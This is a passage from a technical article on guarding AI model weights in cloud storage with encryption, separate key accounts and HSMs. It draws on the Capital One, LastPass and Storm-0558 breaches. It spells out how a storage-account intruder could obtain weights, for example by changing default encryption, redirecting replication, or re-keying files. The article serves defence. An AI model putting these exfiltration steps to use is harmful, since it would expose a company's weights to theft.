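| What the root key protects | One data key per file, or a bucket-level key | The data keys of the files | One account encryption key, or one key per encryption scope |
| Reader intruder without permission on the key | Gets an error | Gets plaintext | Gets plaintext |
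| Administrator intruder who grants itself read access | Gets an error, unless the key policy admits the storage account | Gets plaintext | Gets plaintext |

The table covers server-side encryption with a root key in a separate key account. The AWS column applies only to a thief who has no credential for any role in the key policy. Someone who steals WeightLoader's credential passes both checks and gets plaintext on all three clouds.

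The Google and Azure design lets developers share a file by changing one permission, so a reader can't fail because somebody forgot a second one. For most data, a company mainly wants to own the key, log its use and be able to disable it, and a service identity is enough for that. But with server-side encryption on these two clouds, a reader needs permission to read the files, not to use the key, so a separate key account gives an AI company much less protection from storage administrators than the name "customer-managed key" suggests.

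### Why a role that writes checkpoints can usually read them

During training, a program regularly saves the current weights as a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. Ideally, the role that saves checkpoints would be unable to decrypt them. In the AWS design, however, the role needs permission to decrypt unless it uploads each checkpoint in a single request.

AWS's *Uploading and copying objects using multipart upload in Amazon S3* advises customers to upload files of 100 megabytes (MB) or more in parts. With parts of 100 MB, a 5 GB file takes 52 calls to S3:

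1. One call starts the upload. The role needs permission to generate a data key.
2. Fifty calls upload the parts. S3 uses the same data key for each part, so it has to get that key unwrapped again, and the role needs permission to decrypt.
3. One call finishes the upload. S3 decrypts the parts and joins them into a single file.

The KMS can't distinguish S3's requests to unwrap a data key for writing from its requests to unwrap one for reading. Both come from S3 on behalf of the same role and concern the same file or bucket. A key policy that allows unwrapping for writes therefore also allows it for reads.

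The role still needs S3's read permission to download anything, and the company can withhold that. Copying a file into a new upload doesn't get around this, because it also requires read permission on the original. But a training program usually has read permission, because it has to load the latest checkpoint after a crash. Anyone who takes over the program can read earlier checkpoints too. The company could use one role for saving and another for restoring, and enable the second only when a run restarts.

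That separation doesn't hold against an intruder with administrator rights if the saving role belongs to the storage account. The intruder can give the role the missing read permission, take on the role and download the weights, because the key policy already lets the role decrypt. The company could avoid granting the decrypt permission by saving smaller files, each in one request, but at 100 MB per file the 2 TB would become 20,000 files. Keeping the saving role in the training account is simpler.

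On Google Cloud, the uploading program needs no permission on the key, but the service agent needs permission to decrypt, even for uploads. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes*, uploads have failed without that permission since March 12, 2026. A project whose agent can't decrypt therefore can't store new weights either.

### S3 Bucket Keys and the checks they skip

Normally S3 calls the KMS for each request that involves an encrypted file. Reading the 400 files takes at least 400 calls, and the KMS checks the key policy and writes a log entry every time. An optional feature, S3 Bucket Keys, reduces the number of calls by up to 99 percent, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*.

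With S3 Bucket Keys on, S3 obtains a short-lived key for the bucket from the KMS and uses it to create the data keys for new files. S3 can reuse this bucket-level key for later requests without calling the KMS, so the KMS doesn't check the key policy for those requests. But S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester, and it treats two roles as different requesters. StorageReader therefore can't use a key that S3 fetched for WeightLoader, and the KMS refuses StorageReader on its first attempt.

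A thief who has stolen WeightLoader's credential is in a better position, because AWS later changed the feature so that sessions of the same role can share a bucket-level key if they have the same restrictions. If a real inference server has just loaded the weights, S3 may already hold the bucket-level key it needs to decrypt them for the thief, and the theft may leave no new entry in the KMS log. If the KMS key's managers remove WeightLoader from the key policy during the theft, S3 can keep decrypting the weights until the bucket-level key expires.

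Bucket keys also make the KMS log less precise. Each entry identifies only the bucket instead of the file, and the number of entries no longer shows how many files somebody read. At the advertised maximum saving, 400 calls would become four. The lost detail matters because an intruder in the storage account can't alter the copy of the KMS log in the separate key account. S3 can keep its own record of reads, but the company would have to send that record to another account to protect it from the same intruder.

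Conditions in the key policy lose detail as well, and a rule that ties the key to one file stops working.

AWS designed bucket keys for workloads that read millions or billions of files. A company with 400 large files saves little and can leave the feature off. It should check the setting on each file as well as on the bucket, since an uploading program can turn the feature on or off for a single file. Changing the bucket's setting does not affect existing files until somebody copies them with the new setting.

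### Encrypting the weights before upload

On any cloud, a company can require the reader to have permission to use the key by encrypting the weights itself before upload. Cloud Storage then has no access to the company's keys. It adds its own layer of encryption on arrival and removes only that layer on download, as Google Cloud's *Client-side encryption keys* explains. An attacker using StorageReader would receive 5 GB of ciphertext and a wrapped data key. To decrypt the file, the attacker would have to call the KMS as StorageReader, and the KMS would deny the request.

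Google Cloud's *Client-side encryption with Tink and Cloud KMS* describes how Tink, Google's free encryption library, does envelope encryption on the company's own machine. The identity that runs the program needs permission on the root key, whereas with server-side encryption only the service agent does. The key project's managers therefore decide who can read the weights, and a storage project administrator can't add a reader without them.

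Azure's storage library has a similar option, client-side encryption, which can take its root key from a key vault. The developer's guide *Blob Storage Client-Side Encryption* (2022) explains that anyone with access to an Azure storage account can read files under the ordinary encryption, but someone who downloads a client-side encrypted file through Azure's web portal sees only encrypted data. Once the developer has configured the library, the code that reads and writes files doesn't need to change.

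A ready-made tool that reads weights straight from a bucket may lack the decryption step, though some tools include it. Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large datasets, offers client-side encryption for S3, according to Apache Hadoop's *Working with Encrypted S3 Data*.

Google's sample program is also intended for small files, because it reads a whole file into memory before decrypting it. To decrypt a 5 GB file this way, a server would need enough memory to hold both the ciphertext and the plaintext, so the company would want a program that processes each file in pieces. The sample also ties each file's encryption to its location in the bucket. This prevents an attacker from swapping two files unnoticed, but the company has to encrypt a file again whenever it moves it.

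The company also has to deal with errors in the encryption code. Microsoft replaced the first version of its client-side encryption because of a vulnerability, and customers had to update their programs to be safe. Microsoft also found a bug in versions 12.11.0-beta.2 to 12.21.1 of its .NET library, in a function for changing the key that protects a file's data key. The bug put some customers' data at risk, though it didn't affect the type of key that Azure Key Vault uses.

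All three clouds still support client-side encryption, since they can store ciphertext like any other data, but their advice differs. Microsoft urges customers to use server-side encryption wherever they can, mainly because it takes less work to manage. That suits a company worried about stolen disks, but StorageReader can still read the weights. AWS suggested client-side encryption as one alternative for customers affected by its restrictions on request-supplied keys (AWS News, *Advanced notice*, 2025).

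### Sending a key with each request

The company can also leave decryption to the storage service but supply the data key itself every time. AWS calls this "server-side encryption with customer-provided keys", or SSE-C. Google speaks of customer-supplied keys and Azure of customer-provided keys. To connect the method to a separate key account, the company could have each file's key wrapped under its root key and keep a list of the 400 wrapped keys. A read would then go as follows:

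1. The inference server takes the file's wrapped key from the list and asks the KMS to unwrap it. The KMS checks the server's own permission on the root key.
2. The server sends the plaintext key to the storage service along with its read request, over an encrypted connection.
3. The storage service checks the server's permission to read the file, decrypts the file with the supplied key, and returns the plaintext.
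4. The storage service discards the key.

StorageReader passes the permission check in step 3 but has no key to send, so it gets an error on any of the three clouds. An intruder with administrator rights who grants themselves read access also lacks the key and gets the same error. Google and Azure keep a hash of the key, which they can use to check the key sent with a later request but not to decrypt anything.

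With client-side encryption, a thief who has read access but no data keys can copy 2 TB of ciphertext and wait for a chance to get the keys. Server-side encryption prevents this because the storage service doesn't hand over the ciphertext, so a thief who later steals the keys must still have read access at that time. But the storage service handles the keys and the plaintext during each request, so the company has to trust the provider with both.

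The company also has to keep track of the keys, and it can't recover a file if it loses the key. Many of the provider's other services can't read the data because they don't have the key. None of the three providers lets customers download these files through its web console.

AWS has made SSE-C harder to use. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced on April 6 that S3 would disable it for all new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* confirms that the change took effect that month in 37 regions, but not in Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates. A company can still turn SSE-C on for a new bucket with a separate request, but it has less reason to than on the other clouds because S3 with a KMS key already checks the reader's permission. AWS's *Using server-side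 encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* says most modern workloads no longer use the method because sharing keys with other users and services is impractical.

Google Cloud allows customer-supplied keys unless a bucket's settings forbid them. Since April 2026, a company has been able to choose which types of encryption a bucket accepts for new files. Google's sample code labels a ban on customer-supplied keys "Ransomware Protection", because an attacker can use the same feature to lock files with a key that the company doesn't have. Google Cloud says its command-line tool accepts up to 100 extra keys for decryption, so a company with a different key for each of the 400 files would have to download them in several batches. Google's service for moving data between storage systems doesn't support files encrypted with customer-supplied keys.

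Azure has offered customer-provided keys since 2019 at no extra charge, and the keys can come from any key store. Microsoft notes that Azure can't replicate files encrypted this way to a second Azure storage account. To change a key, the customer must download the file and upload it again with the new key. Doing this for all 2 TB of weights would take about 53 minutes of transfer time at 10 gigabits per second, and the machine doing it would handle the complete weights in plaintext.

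For an AI company on Google Cloud or Azure, client-side encryption is usually better than request-supplied keys. It keeps the plaintext away from the storage service, and few programs load the weights, so the company has little code to change. Request-supplied keys suit a company that can't add decryption to its loading program but can change the requests the program sends.

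## Does a separate key account stop an intruder in the storage account?

A company that moves its root key into a key account is relying on an argument that it may never have written down. For an administrator intruder, who controls the storage account and has no rights anywhere else, the argument has five premises:

1. The intruder can obtain only ciphertext.
2. The intruder can't assume any identity that may use the key.
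3. The intruder can't reach the key account or a person who controls it.
4. The intruder can't change the encryption of future checkpoints or where they go.
5. No plaintext copy of the weights is within the intruder's reach.

If all five premises are true, the intruder can't read the weights. The argument fails if even one is false, and some are much easier to get wrong than others. It also covers only secrecy. An administrator of the storage account can still delete all 400 files without using the key.

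### Premise 1: the intruder can obtain only ciphertext

This is true on any cloud if the company uses client-side encryption, meaning it encrypts its files before upload. With server-side encryption, it is true only on AWS, because the storage services of Google Cloud and Azure decrypt files for any identity permitted to read them, including one the administrator has just created. The remaining premises therefore matter on AWS and on any cloud where the company uses client-side encryption.

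A thief who has copied client-side encrypted files can keep looking for the keys after losing access to the storage account. Server-side encryption on S3 seems to prevent this, except for files that the company encrypts by sending its own key with each request. According to AWS's *Replicating encrypted objects (SSE-S3, SSE-KMS, DSSE-KMS, SSE-C)*, S3 can replicate such files to another bucket with no permissions beyond those that any replication needs. An intruder with administrator access could have S3 copy them to a bucket in the intruder's own account and keep them there while looking for the keys.

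### Premise 2: the intruder can't assume any identity that may use the key

The theft from Capital One, a large American bank, shows how encryption fails when this premise is false. The bank kept credit card applications in rented cloud storage. The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, reconstructed the theft from three commands that the thief had saved in a file:

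1. The first command passed through a misconfigured firewall to one of the bank's servers, which ran it and gave out the credentials of a role. The role's name contained "WAF", the usual abbreviation for a web application firewall.
2. The second command used that role to list the bank's buckets, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied files from the buckets that the role had permission to read.

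The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Capital One (2019) said it encrypted its data as a standard practice, but that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data."

Capital One didn't explain how. The role may have had permission to use the key, or the files may have been encrypted with a key that the cloud provider managed, with no key policy to keep the role out. If the role had permission, moving the key to another account would have made no difference, because the request would still have come from a permitted role. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes a similar problem with the storage permissions, where the stolen credentials already allowed their holder to view and copy data, so the thief's commands passed as legitimate. According to the indictment, the same person copied data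 from more than 30 organisations.

A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If the files had been encrypted under a customer-managed key whose policy left out the firewall's role, the copying would have failed. Stopping this theft didn't require a separate key account, because the thief had only that one role and couldn't edit policies.

Some of the data stayed protected. Capital One had replaced selected fields, mainly Social Security and account numbers, with generated substitutes, and recovering the originals required a different method and different keys. Capital One reported that the thief didn't get past this second layer and that over 99 percent of Social Security numbers were safe, although about 140,000 were exposed. A bank can protect a field this way because few of its programs need the real number. Similarly, usually no program in an AI company's storage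 account needs the weights in plaintext, so the company can leave every role in that account out of the key policy.

An administrator intruder is harder to keep out than the Capital One thief, because an administrator can take on any role in the account by rewriting the rules on who may assume it. The company therefore has to check all of those roles, including ones that nobody has used for years. A key policy that names the whole storage account fails at once. Other failures are less obvious:

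- A role that replicates KMS-encrypted files to a second region needs permission to decrypt them, and it normally belongs to the account that stores the originals.
- A program that checks or converts each new checkpoint may run in the storage account, next to the files, under a role that can decrypt. An administrator can replace the program and keep the role.
- A grant may allow decryption to an identity in the storage account without appearing in the key policy.
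- A role in another account may accept logins from the storage account.

The last of these is easy to create by following ordinary instructions. In AWS's walkthrough on separating duties, the person setting up the key manager's role, KeyCustodian, specifies who may assume it by entering an account number, which covers the whole account. If the company's staff have their logins in the storage account, someone could enter that account's number. The storage account's administrators could then still assume the role and manage the key, even though the key is in a separate account under a well-written policy.

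To test this premise, the company should list every identity in the storage account and every role elsewhere that trusts the storage account, then compare them with the key policy and the key's grants. One role may be able to assume another, so the check has to follow each chain to its end. This takes perhaps a day for one key with two or three users, but the company has to repeat it whenever somebody adds a role.

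### Premise 3: the intruder can't reach the key account or a person who controls it

An attacker stole customer backups from LastPass, a password manager company, in 2022 after obtaining the keys from an employee. The fullest official account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

LastPass kept the backups in S3 and sent its own encryption key with each request. Reading them took three secrets. One was that backup key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form among its source code. Another was the key that decrypted the backup key, which four senior employees had in their work password vaults. The third was an access key for AWS. The theft went as follows:

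1. By 11 August 2022, an attacker had taken over a developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. The haul included the encrypted backup key, useless on its own.
2. On 12 August, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four senior employees, through a known flaw in a program for streaming films and music, and recorded the master password as the engineer typed it.
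3. The attacker used the password and a stolen browser cookie, which marked the device as trusted, to get past the second login check and open the engineer's work vault. The vault contained both the decryption key and the AWS access key.
4. Between 19 August and 22 September, the attacker copied the backup database.

My TechDecisions reports LastPass's explanation that the decryption keys were available from only two places and that the attacker targeted one of the four engineers who could get them. The ICO is more cautious and says it has no evidence confirming that the same person or group carried out both break-ins. In either case, the attacker got around the file encryption through an engineer with access to the keys, without breaking the encryption itself.

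LastPass kept its encrypted backup key in one system, and kept the decryption key for it and the AWS access key outside that system. But one vault held everything that the attacker still lacked, and one person could open it from home. The vault's entries included "access and decryption keys needed to access the AWS S3 LastPass production backups", according to LastPass's account, which Alberta's privacy regulator quotes (Alberta OIPC, 2023). An AI company makes the same mistake if it puts the key in a second account and then gives one engineer administrator rights in both.

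LastPass also underestimated the first theft. It changed its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August but believed the backup key was safe because the thief had only an encrypted copy. On 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault. With client-side encryption, an intruder who has copied the 400 files also has 400 encrypted data keys. After that intruder loses access to the storage account, the people who can use or manage the root key become the obvious next targets.

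The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 over the data of about 1.6 million British customers. It faulted LastPass for letting staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link their work and private vaults so that one master password opened both. It didn't fault the encryption. LastPass banned the linking in May 2023 and finished giving all employees company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024.

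A key account on AWS would have been better than LastPass's design in one respect, because a root key stays in the KMS, whereas LastPass's decryption key was text that a thief could copy and use anywhere. A thief who has taken over KeyCustodian's login has to change the key policy, which leaves a record, and also find a way to read the bucket. Still, KeyCustodian has few managers, their names may be easy to find, and an attacker could get in through any of their laptops. The company should give them separate devices for this work and no access to the weights. It should also change their credentials after any break-in at the storage account, even without evidence that the attacker went further.

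Customers' passwords in the LastPass backups were encrypted a second time, with keys derived from master passwords that LastPass never held. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had read the customers' passwords in unencrypted form. An AI company can't do the same for its own weights. Its servers have to decrypt them, so some person or program at the company will always be able to obtain the keys.

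### Premise 4: the intruder can't redirect future checkpoints

The first three premises concern files that already exist. An intruder who can't open them may stay in the storage account and wait for the next version of the model. Training runs save checkpoints regularly, and an administrator controls the settings that apply to new ones.

The simplest attack changes the bucket's default encryption. AWS's *Setting default server-side encryption behavior for Amazon S3 buckets* explains that S3 applies the default to any upload that doesn't specify encryption. In the example, the attack would work like this:

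1. The intruder changes the bucket's default from the root key in the key account to S3's own keys.
2. The training program uploads its next checkpoint without specifying encryption, as it always has.
3. S3 encrypts the checkpoint with a key that it manages itself, so no key policy applies.
4. The intruder downloads the checkpoint with an ordinary read request.

Nothing breaks, because the inference servers can also load the new checkpoint, which now requires only permission to read the file. The 400 old files stay under the root key, because a new default doesn't affect files already in the bucket. The intruder could instead choose a KMS key in the storage account, which would look more like the company's normal set-up, but the upload would fail if the uploading role had no permission to use that key.

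The company can prevent this by having the training program name the encryption type and the root key's full identifier in every upload. S3 then follows the request and ignores the default. A bucket policy that rejects other keys is a weaker defence, because the storage account's administrator can delete it. The rule is better placed in the uploading role's IAM policy in the training account, where the storage intruder can't edit it. Then, if somebody removes the key from the upload code by mistake, the upload fails instead of going through unprotected.

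The other setting to worry about is replication, which lets an administrator have S3 copy each new file to a second bucket, possibly in a different AWS account. S3 replicates KMS-encrypted files only if the replication rule includes them, and the role that does the copying needs permission to decrypt with the source key and encrypt with the replica's key. An intruder who creates a new replication role can encrypt the replica with their own key, but the role can't decrypt the source files because the key policy in the key account doesn't list it.

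If the intruder has already switched the bucket's default encryption to S3's own keys, S3 can replicate each new checkpoint to the intruder's account without using any KMS key. The size of the weights, which RAND counts as a defence, helps little here because the storage service carries the data inside the provider's network, where monitoring at the edge of the company's own network wouldn't detect it.

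A separate key account offers less protection if the company already replicates its weights to another region as a backup. The replication role then has permission to decrypt, and an administrator of the storage account can point the existing rule at a new bucket and a new key. AWS's sample policies limit such a role to requests that come through S3 and concern the source bucket. The redirected copies meet both conditions, because the decryption request identifies the source bucket, not the destination. The company could instead have a program in the training account upload each checkpoint to both regions, so that no role in the storage account needs the key.

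The key for the second copy should be protected as carefully as the first. When the two buckets belong to different accounts, AWS's console instructions for sharing this key have its owner enter the source account's number, which lets that whole account use the key, including for decryption. If the source account is the storage account, an intruder there would then need only read access to the second bucket to get the weights.

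Instead of using replication, the intruder could write a function, a small program that runs whenever a file arrives in a bucket, to send each new checkpoint elsewhere. The function is treated like any other reader, so with server-side encryption a narrow key policy stops it from reading checkpoints on AWS but not on Google Cloud or Azure. If the company encrypts checkpoints before upload, an intruder who changes defaults, adds replication rules or writes functions gets only ciphertext, whichever cloud the company uses.

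In January 2026, AWS also began letting customers change the key on existing files without copying them (*Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects*, 2026). S3 re-encrypts only the small data key, so the change usually takes milliseconds, even for a 5 GB file. An intruder with administrator access can't use this to move the 400 files off their current key, because the operation requires permission to decrypt and re-encrypt with that key. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* adds that the operation can't move a file from a KMS key back to S3's own keys.

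Somebody who has those permissions for a few minutes can make the access permanent. AWS's sample policy for sharing a key with an outside account includes all the key permissions that the operation needs. If the company had pasted that sample into its key policy with the storage account's number, an intruder in the storage account could create a new root key there and switch all 400 files to it, probably in under a minute. The intruder could then still read the files even if the company corrected the key policy or disabled the original root key. The operation also doesn't change the files' "last modified" dates, so a listing of the bucket would look normal.

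By default, the operation accepts a new customer-managed key only from the account that owns the bucket. If a company's weights are already encrypted with S3's own keys, it can use the operation to re-encrypt them with a key from a separate key account only if both accounts belong to the same organisation and it asks AWS Support first. Otherwise, the company has to copy the files.

The company can also use an organisation-level service control policy to stop identities in the storage account from changing encryption defaults, replication rules or the keys on existing files. Engineers would need a central team's help to make legitimate changes, but these should be rare for a bucket of finished weights. The company should also set an alert for changes to the default encryption, which AWS logs as PutBucketEncryption or DeleteBucketEncryption and can respond to automatically. The alert has to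 go to someone outside the storage account, because the account's administrator could turn off an alarm that runs inside it.

### Premise 5: no plaintext copy is within reach

A separate key protects only encrypted copies. If an engineer once saved an unencrypted copy for a test, or if a server in the storage account loads the weights, the intruder can take the plaintext without needing the key. The inference servers hold decrypted weights whenever they run, which is a reason to keep those servers in their own account and allow no logins from the storage account.

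### What the key account's logs can show

Even if one of these premises is false, the company still has the key account's copy of the KMS log, which the storage intruder can't reach. Such a record could have helped LastPass investigate its first break-in. The attacker covered their tracks on the developer's laptop, and a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. According to the ICO, LastPass never learned how the attacker got in or everything they did.

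The log is most useful for catching mistakes in the key policy. In the example, no identity from the storage account, 222222222222, should ever use the key. If somebody adds that account to the policy by mistake and an intruder uses the key, the key account's log will show an identity from the storage account. The company can raise an alarm at the first such entry, without having to decide how many requests are suspicious. With bucket keys off, the company can also work out afterwards which of the 400 files the intruder opened.

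Failed attempts to use the key are harder to detect. AWS promises the second log entry, the one in the key account, for operations that use the key, and a refused request doesn't use it. The company therefore can't count on the key account to record an intruder whose request is refused. To catch those attempts, it has to send the storage account's logs somewhere else as they are written.

A thief with WeightLoader's credential is even harder to spot, because that role is supposed to decrypt. Suppose the inference account starts 20 servers a day and each one loads all 400 files. The KMS unwraps 8,000 data keys a day, and a theft adds 400, the same as one more server would. An alarm based on the daily total would either miss the theft or go off whenever traffic grew. A company whose servers run for weeks without reloading has a better chance of noticing, since 400 requests stand out on a day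 with no others.

The busier company can compare the number of servers its inference account started with the requests in the key account's log. If the account started 20 servers and the log shows 21 full sets of requests, the extra set needs an explanation. This works only if the servers load the weights in a regular way and S3 makes a separate request for each file. It is also of little use on Google Cloud or Azure with server-side encryption, because every reader looks the same in the key's log.

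Capital One and LastPass both had records of the thefts but found out late. At Capital One, the stolen role listed the bank's buckets, which it never did in normal business, and some commands came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Martini also describes a file that the role opened on the day of the main theft and at no other time between January 1 and July 20, 2019. All of this was in the logs from March 22, but the bank learned of the theft nearly four months later, on July 17, from a stranger's email.

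The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced an 80 million dollar fine in August 2020 (OCC, 2020). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) lists poor handling of alerts and weak controls against data loss among the bank's failings. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

LastPass received an automatic warning from AWS on 15 October 2022, more than three weeks after the attacker had finished copying. The warning went to a mailing list whose recipients all worked for GoTo, a sister company, except one, and for a while nobody was sure who should investigate. LastPass's security team heard about it 18 days later. Separate accounts can cause the same confusion. The key account's managers see the requests but may not know how many servers started that day, while the inference team knows how many started but doesn't see the key log, so the company has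 to decide in advance who investigates.

A fast response matters more for weights than it did for these backups. The LastPass attacker copied data over about five weeks, but an intruder with a fast connection can copy 2 TB of weights in under half an hour. To interrupt the copying, an alarm has to reach someone who can cut off the role, and it has to do so within minutes. If nobody reads it until the next morning, the company can use it only to learn what was taken.

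### The premises against each attacker

The table assumes a root key in a separate key account, with a key policy that leaves out the storage account.

| Premise | Reader intruder | Administrator intruder | Workload intruder | Provider insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can obtain only ciphertext | True with client-side encryption. With server-side encryption, gets an error on AWS and plaintext on Google Cloud and Azure. | Same as for the reader intruder. | False. The server receives plaintext. | False with server-side encryption, because the provider's own service decrypts. |
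| Can't assume an identity that may use the key | True, unless the stolen credential belongs to a permitted role. | True only if no role in the storage account, and no role that trusts it, may use the key. | False. The server's role may use the key. | Depends on the provider's internal controls. |
| Can't reach the key account or its managers | Depends on how well the company protects a few people. | Depends on the same people, who become likelier targets. | Depends on the same people, though the attacker may not need them. | False. The provider runs the key account's KMS. |
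| Can't redirect future checkpoints | True. Permission to read doesn't include changing settings. | False, unless uploads name the key or the company encrypts before upload, and no role in the storage account can decrypt. | True, unless the server's role can change the bucket's settings. | Depends on the provider's internal controls. |
| Has no plaintext copy within reach | True, unless somebody has stored an unencrypted copy. | True only if nothing in the storage account holds or loads decrypted weights. | False. | Usually false once servers in the provider's cloud load the weights. |

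## Hardware security modules: protection against copying a key and against using it

A key policy protects a root key only while the key stays inside the KMS. Anyone who copied the root key could unwrap the company's data keys on their own computer, where no policy applies. Cloud providers guard against copying with HSMs. AWS uses them for its standard root keys, and Google Cloud and Azure offer them as an option. An HSM makes a root key very hard to copy, but it does little to stop a thief from using the key, because it carries out every decryption that the software in front of it has authorised.

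### What an HSM does and what its certificate covers

An HSM is a small computer with a narrow set of commands. It can generate a key, encrypt and decrypt with it, and delete it, but it has no command that returns the plaintext of a key marked "non-extractable". The root key never enters the memory of the server that sends the commands, so malicious software there can't read it.

An HSM doesn't protect data keys from being copied, because they have to leave it in plaintext. With client-side encryption, a thief on an inference server can copy all 400.

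Most cloud HSMs are certified under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. An independent laboratory tests the device, and a programme run by NIST, the US standards institute, reviews the results. According to AWS (2023), the programme covers the device's secure design, including whether it implements its algorithms correctly and how it resists and responds to tampering. The standard has four levels, and the major clouds' HSMs are at Level 3, which requires built-in protection against physical tampering. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) gives the KMS device an overall Level 3 under the current version, FIPS 140-3, while Google's documentation from October 2025 still cites Level 3 under the older FIPS 140-2.

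The certificate applies to the device and does not cover who may use the keys in it. When AWS's KMS devices moved from Level 2 to Level 3 in May 2023, they became harder to tamper with, but a thief with WeightLoader's credential could still decrypt.

### Storm-0558: what an extractable key costs

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with a copy of one of Microsoft's signing keys read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, links it to China. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the attack.

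Microsoft's identity system uses such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that let users into their mailboxes. The attackers used the copied key to sign their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw made the mail service accept it for business and government accounts too, so the attackers could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

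The attackers didn't need access to Microsoft's signing system to do this. Their only other known break-in at Microsoft, through an engineer's account, lasted from April to August 2021. Microsoft believes they stole the key then, though it gave the board no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, the copy still worked 21 months after the break-in ended. If the key had been confined to an HSM, the attackers would have needed access to the signing system for every token they wanted signed, and each request could have left a log entry.

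Microsoft never established how the attackers obtained the key, although it investigated 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed and a snapshot of its memory, containing the key, had been moved to the corporate network. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Whether or not the attackers got the key this way, an HSM would have prevented it from leaking through a memory snapshot, because the key would never have been in the server's memory.

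The Cyber Safety Review Board advised cloud providers to keep keys in isolated systems and to use dedicated HSMs where feasible. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle some workloads, but said providers should still store keys in isolation and release them as little as possible. It also recommended logging all access to these keys and keeping the logs for at least two years after a key expires, because Microsoft had no logs showing when or how the theft happened.

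A stolen encryption key would be worse in one respect. Microsoft ended the forgeries by invalidating the signing key on June 24, eight days after the State Department reported the intrusion. This worked because the mail service checks each token when somebody presents it. Nobody checks anything when a thief decrypts files on their own computer. If a thief had copied the root key $R$ and the client-side encrypted files, the company could disable $R$ in the KMS, and the thief could still compute

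$$k_i = D_R\big(E_R(k_i)\big), \qquad W_i = D_{k_i}\big(E_{k_i}(W_i)\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 400,$$

where $D_k$ means decryption with $k$. The thief could also open any later checkpoint whose data keys the company had wrapped under $R$, as long as they could get the ciphertext.

### The HSMs behind standard AWS keys

On AWS, the company in the example gets this protection by default. AWS staff run the HSMs, but AWS says that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a plaintext root key, which exists only in the HSM's volatile memory while in use. However, if a company creates a multi-Region key to serve its model from several places, the KMS copies the key material from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon Key Management Service*.

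Administrative changes to the HSMs require several Amazon employees. According to AWS, two operators sign a command, then the HSM verifies both signatures and checks that the signers together satisfy its rule for that command. Firmware updates, which could in principle add a way to export keys, also require several people, and a separate group within AWS reviews them.

This quorum (the minimum number of people who must approve an action) protects customers from a lone Amazon employee. It doesn't cover changes to a customer's own key policy, so KeyCustodian can still add a principal with a single request, and the HSM will then decrypt for that principal.

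### The machine-checked proof of AWS KMS

Most of the evidence that AWS staff can't extract keys is AWS's own description of its design. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence for one part of that design. Three of its ten authors worked at AWS. The proof is about 15,000 lines long and is written in EasyCrypt, a program that checks each step of a cryptographic argument.

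The proof concerns domain keys, which are one layer above the customer's root key and encrypt it. A domain is a group of HSMs, human operators and servers that trust one another, and its keys appear in plaintext only in the memory of its HSMs. When membership changes, an HSM re-encrypts the domain keys for all the HSMs on the new membership list.

An attacker might try to get a fake HSM, such as a laptop, onto that list. If this worked, the next update would encrypt the domain keys for the laptop too, and the attacker could read them. To prevent this, an existing HSM accepts a new HSM only if at least $n$ of the domain's operators have signed a statement that the new one is genuine.

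Almeida and colleagues assume that any $n$ genuine operators include at least one honest person, who won't vouch for a fake. If every member of the current list is genuine, every newcomer must then be genuine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later list. The proof allows an attacker to run extra machines, add and remove them, and alter messages between the parts of the system. Such an attacker's chance of breaking the protocol is less than

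$$2\big((q_{\text{ops}} + q_{\text{hid}})\,\epsilon_{\text{sig}} + q_{\text{dom}}\,\epsilon_{\text{aead}} + \epsilon_{\text{cr}} + \epsilon_{\text{mrpke}} + \epsilon_{\text{coll}}\big).$$

Here $q_{\text{ops}}$, $q_{\text{hid}}$ and $q_{\text{dom}}$ are the maximum numbers of operators, HSMs and domain keys. The first four $\epsilon$ terms are the chances of breaking the digital signatures, the encryption used with domain keys, the hash function, and the method of encrypting to many HSMs at once. The last covers accidental collisions between signature keys. If there are 10,000 operators and HSMs in total and the chance of forging a signature is $2^{-128}$, the signature term contributes about $6 \times 10^{-35}$.

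The proof's assumption about people is much less reliable than its mathematics. If $n$ is 2, two dishonest operators acting together can add a fake HSM, and the proof does not protect against this. The proof also assumes that any physical attack on an HSM would cut its power, which would erase its memory.

The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, not the approximately 16,500 lines of Java code that AWS runs. AWS tests the code against the design, and after every change an automatic check confirms that no request can return an unencrypted domain key. Almeida and colleagues call this check a necessary condition for the code to match the protocol, so passing it doesn't guarantee a match.

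The proof also doesn't cover the use of customers' root keys or the rest of the KMS, including the key policy check. The theorem would hold even if the company's key policy let everyone in the storage account decrypt.

### A key store backed by AWS CloudHSM

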